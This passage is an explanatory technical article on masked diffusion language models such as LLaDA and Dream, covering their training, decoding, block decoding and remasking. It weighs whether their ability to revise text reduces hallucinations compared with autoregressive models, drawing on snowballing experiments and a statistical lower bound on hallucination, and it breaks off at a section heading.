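# Whether diffusion language models can revise early errors, and how their hallucinations compare with those of autoregressive models

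## How autoregressive and masked diffusion models write text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write new text. Nearly all large language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and never change what they have already written. The masked diffusion model, the most common kind of diffusion language model, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Because it processes the whole text repeatedly, it seems able to correct its early mistakes, which has led to the claim that it makes fewer false or unsupported statements (hallucinations).

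That claim combines two questions: whether the model can change a wrong word after writing it, and whether such changes make its statements more accurate. The ability to change words doesn't guarantee more accurate statements, because the model must also identify which words are wrong and choose correct replacements.

### Next-token prediction

Language models read and write tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. An autoregressive model splits the probability of a sequence of $L$ tokens into a product of conditional probabilities:

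$$p(x) = p(x^1)\,p(x^2 \mid x^1)\,p(x^3 \mid x^1, x^2)\cdots p(x^L \mid x^1,\dots,x^{L-1})$$

The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any text. The modelling decision is to train a network to estimate these particular factors, each of which is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. In each round of writing, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the decoding program picks one and appends it. A text of $L$ tokens takes $L$ rounds. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, attributes the success of this method to every round being the same task, which lets one set of parameters serve all positions and lets the transformer, the usual network architecture, train on all positions of a text in parallel.

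Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie was born in" and the program picks "Paris", although she was born in Warsaw. The probability of every later token is then conditioned on "Paris". The model may go on to write "or rather in Warsaw", but the procedure has no step for removing "Paris".

### Masked diffusion and its training objective

Diffusion came to language from image generation. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually destroys data. For images, the process adds random noise until nothing of the picture is left. Dieleman dates the first attempts on text to 2021, when researchers replaced the continuous noise with discrete corruption of tokens. Methods that add continuous noise to numerical representations of words followed in 2022, but after 2023 almost all new work was discrete, until continuous methods began to return in 2026. Discrete corruption can replace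 tokens with random other tokens or with a mask token that stands for a blank. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) reports that masking has done best in most comparisons. The best-known open diffusion language models use masking.

One of these is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained at a scale of 8 billion parameters. For each training text $x_0$, the training program draws a masking ratio $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and replaces each token, independently of the others, with a mask with probability $t$. The network reads the result, $x_t$, and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. Its loss is

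$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,x_t^i = \mathrm{M}} \log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where M is the mask, the sum runs over the masked positions only, and the expectation is an average over texts, ratios and random maskings. Each term is a cross-entropy: it is zero when the network gives the true token probability 1, and grows as that probability falls. Take an eight-token sentence with $t = 0.25$ and two tokens hidden, and let the network give the true tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The two terms are 0.22 and 0.92, they add up to 1.14, and the factor $1/t = 4$ turns this into a loss of about 4.6.

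Dividing by $t$ keeps heavily masked texts from dominating training, since they contribute many more terms to the sum than lightly masked ones. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimises directly. *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form from the general theory, where the objective becomes a weighted integral of cross-entropy losses over all masking levels.

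Older masked models such as BERT, used for analysing text, learned with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. LLaDA's training hides anywhere from almost none of the tokens to all of them, so it can start from a completely blank response. It also uses context on both sides of a blank, whereas an autoregressive model uses only the tokens to the left. Nie and colleagues point out that LLaDA's loss equals the average loss of an autoregressive model over all possible orders of the tokens. A masked diffusion model that fills in one token at a time is, in effect, an autoregressive model that can generate tokens in any order.

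The sum leaves out the visible tokens. Training teaches the network to fill blanks but gives it no practice in spotting wrong visible tokens, because every visible token in a training example is the original.

### The decoding loop

After this first stage, Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA on pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the response. During generation, the prompt also stays unmasked, and the model fills in a masked response. The user sets the response length $L$ and the number of denoising steps $N$, and time $t$ decreases from 1 to 0 in steps of $1/N$.

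1. The program places $L$ masks after the prompt.
2. The network reads the prompt and the current state of the response and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The program takes the likeliest token as its guess for the position and notes the probability as the confidence of the guess.
3. With the clock moving from $t$ to $s = t - 1/N$, the program commits the most confident guesses, which means that it writes them into the response, where all later steps will condition on them. It turns the rest, a fraction $s/t$ of the guesses, back into masks.
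4. The program returns to the second operation with the updated response, and stops when no mask is left.

After each step, $L(1-s)$ positions, rounded down, are visible. The paper's pseudocode instead turns that number of positions back into masks, which is correct only at the halfway point; the main text gives the correct fraction. Nie and colleagues compared decoding rules using 512 positions and 256 steps, so the program committed two tokens per step.

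In theory, the model should choose at random which guesses to keep. Choosing by confidence is a heuristic, but it works well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, LLaDA without instruction training scored 52.3% with random choice and 64.7% with the confidence rule. According to *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Dream-7B, another open model, commits about $L/N$ tokens per step at the positions with the lowest entropy, where the network concentrates its probability on few candidates. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a third rule as its baseline. This rule commits every guess above a confidence threshold, and at least one guess per step so that the loop cannot stall. Easy passages therefore take fewer steps.

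### Deferral and revision

Nie and colleagues call the return of weak guesses to masks "low-confidence remasking". It applies only to guesses that were never part of the response, though the name can be misread as removing tokens already accepted. When the network predicts a token with too little confidence, the program leaves a mask in that position. The network's next input contains no record of the guess, so the network cannot compare a new guess with the earlier one. The program is postponing the choice until more of the surrounding text is in place.

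Revision is a change to a committed token. The program can turn the token back into a mask and let the network predict it again, which is remasking in the strict sense, or it can replace the token directly with another. The decoding loop above does neither. The literature uses "remasking" in two senses. Frković and colleagues reserve it for committed tokens, while *LLaDA-V* (2025), on a version of LLaDA that also takes images as input, follows the original usage. Its appendix describes turning a fraction of the newly sampled tokens back into masks while leaving tokens that are already meaningful content unchanged.

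Deferral can still prevent some errors, because a model that would guess badly from little context may guess well from more. An autoregressive model cannot defer in this way, since it must fill the next position at each step. However, deferral only helps when the model's confidence is low, so a wrong guess made with high confidence still goes into the response.

### Why a committed token stays

A committed token stays fixed because of how the masking process works, and the proof is short. At masking level $t$, a position whose original token is $x_0$ shows $x_0$ with probability $1-t$ and a mask with probability $t$. As the level rises, a visible token may become a mask, but a mask never becomes a token again. The next step is to work out what the position showed at a lower level $s < t$, given what it shows at $t$.

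If it shows $x_0$ at level $t$, it must have shown $x_0$ at level $s$ too, since a mask at $s$ would still be a mask at $t$. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The probability of surviving from $s$ to $t$ is $(1-t)/(1-s)$, so

$$P(x_s = x_0 \mid x_t = x_0) = \frac{\frac{1-t}{1-s}\cdot(1-s)}{1-t} = 1$$

If a position is masked at level $t$, it was already masked at level $s$ with probability $s/t$, because everything masked at $s$ is also masked at $t$. With probability $1 - s/t$, it still held its original token at level $s$.

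Generation runs this process backwards. For a masked position, the backward step needs the original token, which is unknown during generation, so the network's prediction takes its place. A visible token stays the same with probability one, so no prediction is needed. Sahoo and colleagues build this rule into their model as "carry-over unmasking", in which the output layer copies every visible token from the input. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) also notes that the only valid transition in the reverse process is from a mask to a token. LLaDA's decoding program gets the same result by assigning every committed token a confidence of 1, whatever its confidence was when it was committed, so that it never ranks among the least confident tokens.

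A masked diffusion model does not change a token once it is visible. The derivation of this rule assumes that visible tokens are correct, which holds in training because they equal the original text by construction. During generation, the visible tokens are the model's own guesses and some of them are wrong, but the same rule still applies. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, call this the "failure to remask" property and note that autoregressive models share the limitation. They also observe that diffusion models in general owe part of their success to repeatedly correcting their output, an ability that masked diffusion lacks. Von Rütte (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Are the Future*, an essay otherwise enthusiastic about the technology, agrees that a masked diffusion model updates each position exactly once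 and cannot take back an erroneous token.

This limit comes from masking and the standard decoding loop, and researchers have worked on both. Wang and colleagues' sampler, ReMDM, turns some committed tokens back into masks during decoding. Training with uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random other tokens, removes the assumption that visible tokens are correct, because a visible token may also be wrong during training. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) gives the permanence of denoised tokens as a key motive for mixing such noise with masks.

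Masked diffusion also has a source of wrong tokens that autoregressive models lack. When the program commits several tokens in one step, the network has predicted each one independently of the others, given the current state of the response (*Twist, Don't Tilt*, 2026). Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the two openings are equally likely and the program samples both words at once, half of the results mix them, as in "She sell" or "They sells". Committing one token per step removes this error but slows generation, and it doesn't prevent errors where the network is confident in a wrong token.

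### An example in four steps

In this example, the prompt is "Where and when was Marie Curie born?" and the correct response is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". Each word is one token, so the response has eight positions. There are four denoising steps, and each commits two tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
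| 1 | Marie 0.96, committed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| 2 | Curie 0.98, committed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| 3 | was 0.90 | was 0.97, committed | fixed | fixed |
| 4 | born 0.85 | born 0.95, committed | fixed | fixed |
| 5 | in 0.60 | in 0.90 | in 0.96, committed | fixed |
| 6 | Paris 0.40 | Paris 0.55 | Paris 0.70, committed | fixed |
| 7 | in 0.45 | in 0.60 | in 0.65 | in 0.97, committed |
| 8 | 1903 0.20 | 1867 0.35 | 1867 0.60 | 1867 0.85, committed |

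In the first step, the network proposes 1903, the year of Curie's first Nobel Prize, for the last position. The confidence is only 0.20, so the program discards the guess. One step later, the response reads "Marie Curie" followed by six masks, and the network proposes 1867, which is correct. This is a new prediction made with more context, not a revision of 1903, because the discarded guess was never in the network's input.

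The place of birth, however, comes out wrong. The program defers "Paris" twice, but even with the added context the network predicts it again, with higher confidence each time. In the third step, "Paris" is one of the two remaining guesses with the highest confidence, so the program adds it to the response. From the fourth step on, the program counts its confidence as 1, although it was 0.70 when the word was added. The network might now predict "Warsaw" if the program hid the sixth position and ran the network again, but the program never does this. The result is "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", a fluent sentence with the right year and the wrong city.

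### Block decoding

Many systems use block decoding. The program divides the response into consecutive blocks, runs the diffusion loop on the first until no masks remain, and then moves to the next.

The instruction-trained version of LLaDA needed blocks when it committed its most confident guesses first. Nie and colleagues had padded its shorter training responses with end-of-text tokens, so the model predicted these tokens with great confidence and filled its responses with them. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 12.9% with the confidence rule alone, 72.0% when the guesses to commit were chosen at random, and 73.8% with the confidence rule inside blocks of 32 tokens. The best block length varies by task. For their published results, Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 tokens on GSM8K, 32 on programming problems, and the full 256 on a harder mathematics benchmark. Frković and colleagues describe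 32 as the current standard for models of this type.

LLaDA adopts blocks only when it generates. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, train models that work in blocks from the start. Their factorisation has the autoregressive form with blocks in place of tokens:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

where $x^b$ is block number $b$ and $x^{<b}$ stands for all the blocks before it. Diffusion models each factor. With a block length of one, the objective becomes equivalent to next-token prediction; with a single block covering the whole text, it is ordinary masked diffusion. The arrangement has practical benefits. The program can store its intermediate results for finished blocks and reuse them, as autoregressive systems do, and the response can have any length.

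However, the model cannot revise a finished block. Later blocks condition on it and the loop never returns to it, so its text is as final as an autoregressive model's. *Set Diffusion* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of the method, since each block must be complete before the next begins, which rules out editing at arbitrary positions. It also limits decoding methods that add revision. If such a method works only on the active block, as the confidence-based remasking method WINO does, it can revise only as far back as the start of that block, and 32 tokens are rarely more than a sentence or two. If "Paris" had been the last word of a block in the example, no such method could have changed it once the block was finished, even if a later paragraph clearly pointed to Warsaw.

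### LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B

Two open models appear repeatedly in research on error correction. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) treats them as having the same masking process but different origins.

Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained the 8.0-billion-parameter model LLaDA-8B from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of text, then on 4.5 million pairs of instructions and responses. The original version did not go through reinforcement learning, a further stage of training used for most commercial chat models.

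Dream-7B comes from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, took the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training with a masked diffusion objective on 580 billion tokens, then on 1.8 million instruction pairs. An autoregressive network learns to use its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, and Ye and colleagues kept this offset to preserve what the weights already encoded. LLaDA instead predicts each masked token at its own position. Dream's training also gives a masked token more weight in the loss when visible tokens are close by.

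Ye and colleagues write that Dream beats LLaDA with a quarter of the training data, 0.6 trillion tokens against 2.3 trillion. That figure covers only Dream's diffusion training. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model that their table lists as trained on 18 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Dream scored 69.5, LLaDA 65.9 and Qwen2.5 71.9. Much of Dream's knowledge presumably comes from Qwen2.5's autoregressive training.

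The difference matters for any comparison of hallucination rates. LLaDA is usually compared with LLaMA3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size from Meta that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as LLaDA. If LLaDA gets more facts wrong than LLaMA3, the cause may be its method of generating text or its smaller training set. Dream and Qwen2.5 are more closely matched in knowledge, but not perfectly, because Dream's 580 billion tokens of further training can both add facts and overwrite them.

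### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported. It is extrinsic if knowledge of the world contradicts or does not support it, as when a model given no source text names the wrong city in answer to a question about Marie Curie. It is intrinsic if the input contradicts or does not support it, as when a summary makes a claim that is not in the article.

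Researchers classify hallucinations in different ways. In the older surveys that *HAD* (2025) reviews, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts a source text, while an extrinsic one adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute. These definitions suited translation and summarisation, where a source always exists. For general-purpose models, other researchers proposed separating factuality, meaning agreement with real-world facts, from faithfulness to the input, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) returned to the older terms but redefined an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and it treats factual error as a separate problem.

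Examples from Bang and colleagues show how the standards differ. In one, a model whose training data end in September 2023 outputs that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This was false by the end of 2024, so it is an error by the standard of world knowledge, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model is given a document that wrongly states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. If the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but is still an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

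Consistency with the training data is the fairer standard for judging a single model, since nobody can expect a model to know what was not in its training data. This standard is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a training corpus. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about invented things, such as a nonexistent bookstore, where the right response is to decline. In practice, then, their test of recall also compares answers with a reference work. A model that declines whenever it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, so a low hallucination rate can reflect caution as well as accuracy.

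Wrong tokens and hallucinations only partly overlap. "She sell" contains a wrong token, but the error adds no false claim. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", every word fits its context, so a procedure that looks for words that don't fit may well miss the error. Even if it flagged "Paris", it could revise it to "Vienna", which is also false.

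## Theoretical arguments for and against fewer hallucinations

The argument that diffusion should reduce hallucinations is that it could let a model correct early mistakes. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) write in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that in an autoregressive model "mistakes are permanent". An early error then spreads through the rest of the output. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris and, two sentences later, that she first moved to Paris as a student. The second sentence conflicts with the first, which an autoregressive model can no longer change. A diffusion model processes both sentences at every step, so it could give the first "Paris" a low probability once the later sentence is in place, and replace it.

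Companies that build diffusion models have made versions of this argument. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, the web page for an experimental model announced in May 2025, promises error correction during generation "for more consistent outputs". Brendan O'Donoghue, one of the project's leads, told VentureBeat for its article *Beyond GPT architecture* that sampling introduces errors in diffusion as it does in autoregression, but that the tokens go back into the network, which then has a chance to correct them. Neither the page nor O'Donoghue mentions false statements. The article adds that such corrections reduce hallucinations, but cites no measurement. The most direct claim comes from Ermon, chief executive of the start-up Inception Labs, who writes in *Introducing Mercury, the World's First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model* that diffusion models "can correct mistakes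 and hallucinations" because they continually refine their output. He gives no hallucination figures either.

Researchers who favour diffusion apply the argument more narrowly. Kuleshov and colleagues exclude standard masked diffusion unless developers add remasking or train the network to overwrite tokens. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Are the Future*, von Rütte argues for uniform noise because its training consists entirely of finding and fixing randomly replaced tokens.

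An autoregressive model is trained to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including any errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Dieleman lists it among the theoretical flaws that the first discrete diffusion models seemed to address in 2021. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes hallucination itself as a drift into fluent but unsupported text during autoregressive generation. However, masked diffusion models have the same mismatch, which *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) names as one of two sources of error in these models. Exposure bias is therefore an argument for letting models revise their text, and only indirectly an argument for diffusion.

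### The snowballing experiments

The main evidence that early errors cause later ones comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested whether language models state falsehoods only because they lack knowledge, or also because the falsehoods are consistent with what the models have already written. They built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set is about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, the second about whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether any series of flights from a list of twelve connects two cities.

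Zhang and colleagues expected that no transformer could answer these questions in a single pass of the network, but that the yes/no format would still lead models to answer immediately. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of GPT-3.5's. If that first word is wrong, the model has to either contradict itself or justify the answer with false claims.

They then extracted the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 is not prime because it factors into 3 × 3577 (the product is actually 10731). When asked separately whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it answered "No". They counted a false claim as a snowballed hallucination if the model rejected it when asked about it separately.

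On average across the three sets, GPT-4 answered 83% of the questions wrongly and rejected 87% of its own false claims. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, answered 67% wrongly and rejected 94% of its false claims. GPT-3.5 answered 60% wrongly and rejected about two thirds. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in March 2024 with the version of GPT-4 available then, it answered 76% wrongly and rejected 93%.

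Changing the decoding method did little to reduce errors. More random sampling left error rates roughly unchanged. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, could in principle let a correct opening replace a wrong one that initially scored higher. With ten candidates, LLaMA-2 made fewer errors on questions about primes and flights but more on questions about senators, and the total stayed at exactly 1,000 wrong answers out of 1,500.

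Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked much better for the two GPT models. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. Results for LLaMA-2 were mixed. The gain shrank when Zhang and colleagues put three problems in each question. Both GPT models then got more than half of the questions wrong, and over 65% of those errors snowballed.

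A weakness of the experiments is that every question within a set has the same correct answer. A model with a habit of answering "No" would fail all the prime questions and then pass the follow-up questions, where "No" is correct, without any snowballing. In the 2024 repeat, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 prime questions wrong, far worse than a coin toss, so this habit probably accounts for part of the result. It cannot account for the results on the senator and flight questions, where the wrong first answer is "Yes".

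GPT-4 also answered the follow-up questions in a new session, so it rejected the factor 3 without its wrong answer or explanation in its input. A diffusion model that re-predicts the opening "No" would still have "It can be factored into 3 × 3577" in its input, and that sentence supports the error. To reproduce GPT-4's conditions, the program would have to hide the explanation as well. The experiments show that a model can hold the information needed to reject a claim it has just made, but they don't show whether it can use that information while the rest of the faulty text is in its input.

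Deferring the answer might help here, because a masked diffusion model could fill in the working first and the "Yes" or "No" last. An autoregressive model can do this only if it writes the answer at the end. Von Rütte makes a related point about problems where the first step is hard but the rest are easy once it is right, such as a Sudoku filled in from the left. However, whether the program defers the answer depends on the network's confidence, which can be high before any working exists, as GPT-4's tendency to open with a wrong answer suggests.

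### Tokens committed in the same step

Masked diffusion also makes errors that generating one token at a time avoids, such as "She sell", when the model samples several tokens independently in one step. If a two-word gap should hold "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, sampling the words independently produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

The same mechanism can turn true statements into false ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half to each of two true sentences, "Curie was born in 1867" and "Einstein was born in 1879". If it samples the name and the year independently in the same step, half of the sentences it produces will give the wrong year, though all of them will be grammatical.

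Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, whose own example is "New City" from a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City", measure the problem with a quantity called conditional total correlation:

$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the response with tokens $y_i$, and $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. In the New York example, each word carries one bit of uncertainty and so does the pair, because either word determines the other. The total correlation is therefore $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If the program fills in a response in one step, the distance between its distribution and the true one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least $C$, even for a perfectly trained network. With several steps, the bound is the sum of the correlations among tokens filled in at the same step, so it is zero when each step fills in only one token.

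Kang and colleagues applied this to simple list operations. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero, so a perfect model can do it in one step. Shuffling a list is much harder, because two positions filled in the same step may receive the same item. For ten items, their formula gives a success rate of 0.04% in one step, about 25% with two tokens per step, and 100% with one token per step.

The confidence rule can fail when the task is to replace one randomly chosen item in a list. If the list has ten items, the network correctly assigns each a 90% probability of staying the same. With a threshold below 90%, the program accepts all ten guesses at once and changes nothing, so the list is certain to be wrong even though each guess was well founded.

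To test the analysis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on each operation and had it fill in only the list items. Its accuracy followed the formulas. They then built a benchmark of realistic tasks that are trivial for people and autoregressive models, and found that parallel decoding severely reduced quality. Existing rules for choosing how many tokens to commit adapted poorly to task difficulty.

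The number of steps needed depends on what counts as an error. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures. Token error rate, which the paper defines as perplexity, reflects how well the model predicts each token on average, and tracks fluency. Sequence error rate is the probability that the model outputs a sequence that the target language never produces, so one bad token makes the whole sequence wrong. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of 1,000-token texts would contain an error.

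Feng and colleagues prove that, for languages in which each token depends only on the $n-1$ before it, a well-trained masked diffusion model gets within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best token error rate in a number of steps of order $(n-1)/\epsilon^n$. This number grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks, but it does not depend on the length of the text. They also study sequence error, the share of whole outputs that are wrong. They construct a language with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, based on a hidden Markov model (a chain of unobserved states that emits the tokens), for which sequence error exceeds one half when the number of steps is some fixed fraction of the length. Low sequence error for that language requires steps in proportion to length, which removes the speed advantage over an autoregressive model.

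The experiments agree with the theory. On artificial languages, masked diffusion matched the perplexity of autoregressive models in about 64 steps for sequences of up to 512 tokens. It still made sequence errors after 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive models made none. On ordinary English text of 1,024 tokens, a small diffusion model needed only 32 steps to match the perplexity of GPT-2 medium. On GSM8K, however, the accuracy of a model with 1.1 billion parameters dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens.

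*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) gives a result that looks more favourable, in which the sampling error falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ steps. But the bound also contains the mutual information between each token and the rest of the text, summed over all tokens. If the information per token stays about the same, this sum grows with the length of the text. The number of steps must then also grow to keep the error constant, which is consistent with the sequence-error result.

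These theorems cover standard masked diffusion without revision, and a sequence error as Feng and colleagues define it is not the same as a falsehood. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, but it is a possible English sentence, so a model of English that produces it makes no sequence error. The results do show that fast masked diffusion starts at a disadvantage. Parallel decoding causes some of the errors that revision can fix, so revision can improve on unrevised diffusion without improving on autoregression.

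### A lower bound that ignores the order of writing

Another line of theory attributes many hallucinations to learning from limited data, whatever the generation method. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. The training data follow a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The trained model is a distribution $\hat p$ over the same texts, and its error rate, err, is the probability it gives to $E$.

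They compare writing with a yes/no task: given a text, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test texts come from $p$ and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task by accepting a text when $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Call the set of accepted texts $A$, and the classifier's rate of mistakes $\mathrm{err_{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"). Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err_{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

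A model that cannot tell valid texts from errors must therefore write errors. The proof takes only a few lines, and it settles whether the result depends on next-token prediction. The classifier makes a mistake when it rejects a valid text or accepts an error, so

$$2\,\mathrm{err_{iiv}} = p(\text{not } A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}$$

Every accepted text has probability above $1/|E|$ under the model, so the second term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. The first term is at most $\hat p(\text{not } A) + \delta$. The rejected texts are either errors or valid texts. The errors have total probability $\hat p(E \setminus A)$. Each valid text has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. Since $\hat p(E \cap A)$ and $\hat p(E \setminus A)$ add up to err, the bound follows.

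The proof uses only the probabilities of finished texts, without reference to token order, masks, or any revisions made along the way. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction. They reject the idea that hallucinations come mainly from openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on" that leave a model with no good continuation. They write that the fact that a model produces one word at a time is no more statistically significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

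The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small, meaning that the model gives the accepted texts about the right total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. Their argument applies less directly to masked diffusion models, which train on an upper bound of the negative log-likelihood. Decoding can also change the distribution in both diffusion and autoregressive models, since always taking the most confident guess produces different texts from sampling. The inequality still applies fully to diffusion models, but whether $\delta$ is small has to be checked for each model and decoding method.

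Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern links a person's name to the date, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one with no training after pretraining, to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, derived the original version of this result. *Innovation* (2026) restates it as a rule that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate at which facts are missing from its training data.

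The bound is a minimum, so two models with the same bound can still hallucinate at different rates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a particular architecture can add errors, and revision might remove those. Revision cannot supply a birthday that was never in the data. A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know", but its training has to reward that answer, and most benchmarks score it zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. Diffusion and autoregressive models have the same incentive to guess.

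The statistical argument and the snowballing experiments are compatible. Kalai and colleagues set computation aside in their remark about producing one word at a time, while Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model can get wrong by answering before it has done enough computation. Whether 10733 is prime can be worked out from the number itself, but no amount of computation would reveal a stranger's birthday.

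### What repeated prediction converges to

Suppose the program can revise any token any number of times. It hides a token, has the model predict it again from the rest of the text, and repeats this at other positions. The text moves towards what is probable under the model, which may not be true.

In an invented example, a model fills in the city and present-day country of Marie Curie's birth. It assigns probability 0.60 to "Paris, France", 0.30 to "Warsaw, Poland", and 0.05 to each of the two mismatched pairs. The table compares the results of sampling both words in one step with those after many rounds of re-prediction.

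| Text | Both words sampled in one step | After repeated re-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 42% | 60% |
| Warsaw, Poland | 12% | 30% |
| Paris, Poland | 23% | 5% |
| Warsaw, France | 23% | 5% |

Re-prediction reduces mismatches from 46% to 10%, and both entirely correct and entirely wrong texts become more common. The share of texts that name the wrong city is 65% in both columns.

The second column follows from a standard argument about repeated sampling. If two texts, $x$ and $x'$, differ in one word and share the rest, $r$, the program moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $P(x')/P(r)$ and back with probability $P(x)/P(r)$. If texts already occur in the proportions $P$, the flow in each direction is $P(x)P(x')/P(r)$, so the two flows cancel and the proportions don't change. Actual networks only approximate this, since their predictions at different positions need not fit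 a single joint distribution. Von Rütte nonetheless observes that generation with uniform noise strongly resembles Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes this kind of repeated sampling, and simulated annealing, a related method that searches for good solutions by making random changes.

If the program always picks the most likely word instead of sampling, it can get stuck. If the country is "France", "Paris" has a probability of 0.60/0.65, or 92%. If the country is "Poland", "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.30/0.35, or 86%. Both matching pairs are therefore stable, and a text that reads "Paris, France" stays that way. A text that reads "Paris, Poland" changes to the correct "Warsaw, Poland" if the program re-predicts the city first, but to the incorrect "Paris, France" if it re-predicts the country first.

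As a text builds on an error, more of it agrees with the error, which can make the error harder to detect. *The Hallucination Snowball* illustrates this with a chain of four AI agents writing financial analyses. The experimenters inserted 346 false claims at the first stage, and later agents turned raw figures into calculations and then into prose. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the false claims at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. The experiment used separate agents rather than a single diffusion model, but a model that revises its own text faces a similar difficulty. By the time it reconsiders a mistaken "Paris", it may have already written about a French childhood that fits.

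Descriptions of revision sometimes equate a token's probability with its correctness. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, on its open model DiffusionGemma, says that a correct token keeps a high probability, and that the program replaces a token with random noise when its probability drops below a threshold. Probability is a fair guide to correct spelling and grammatical agreement, but it is a guide to facts only when what the model has learned is right. Training may not help much with this problem because, as von Rütte concedes, most random replacements are obviously out of place and so give little practice with errors that fit their context. He proposes using noise that resembles the model's own mistakes.

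Re-prediction can still correct a false statement when the new context contains relevant information. A retrieved document that mentions Warsaw, or a later sentence that the model gets right, can make the true answer more probable than the false one. In that case the model already had the information it needed, but committed to the wrong answer before that information could affect its prediction.

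### Corrections written later in the text

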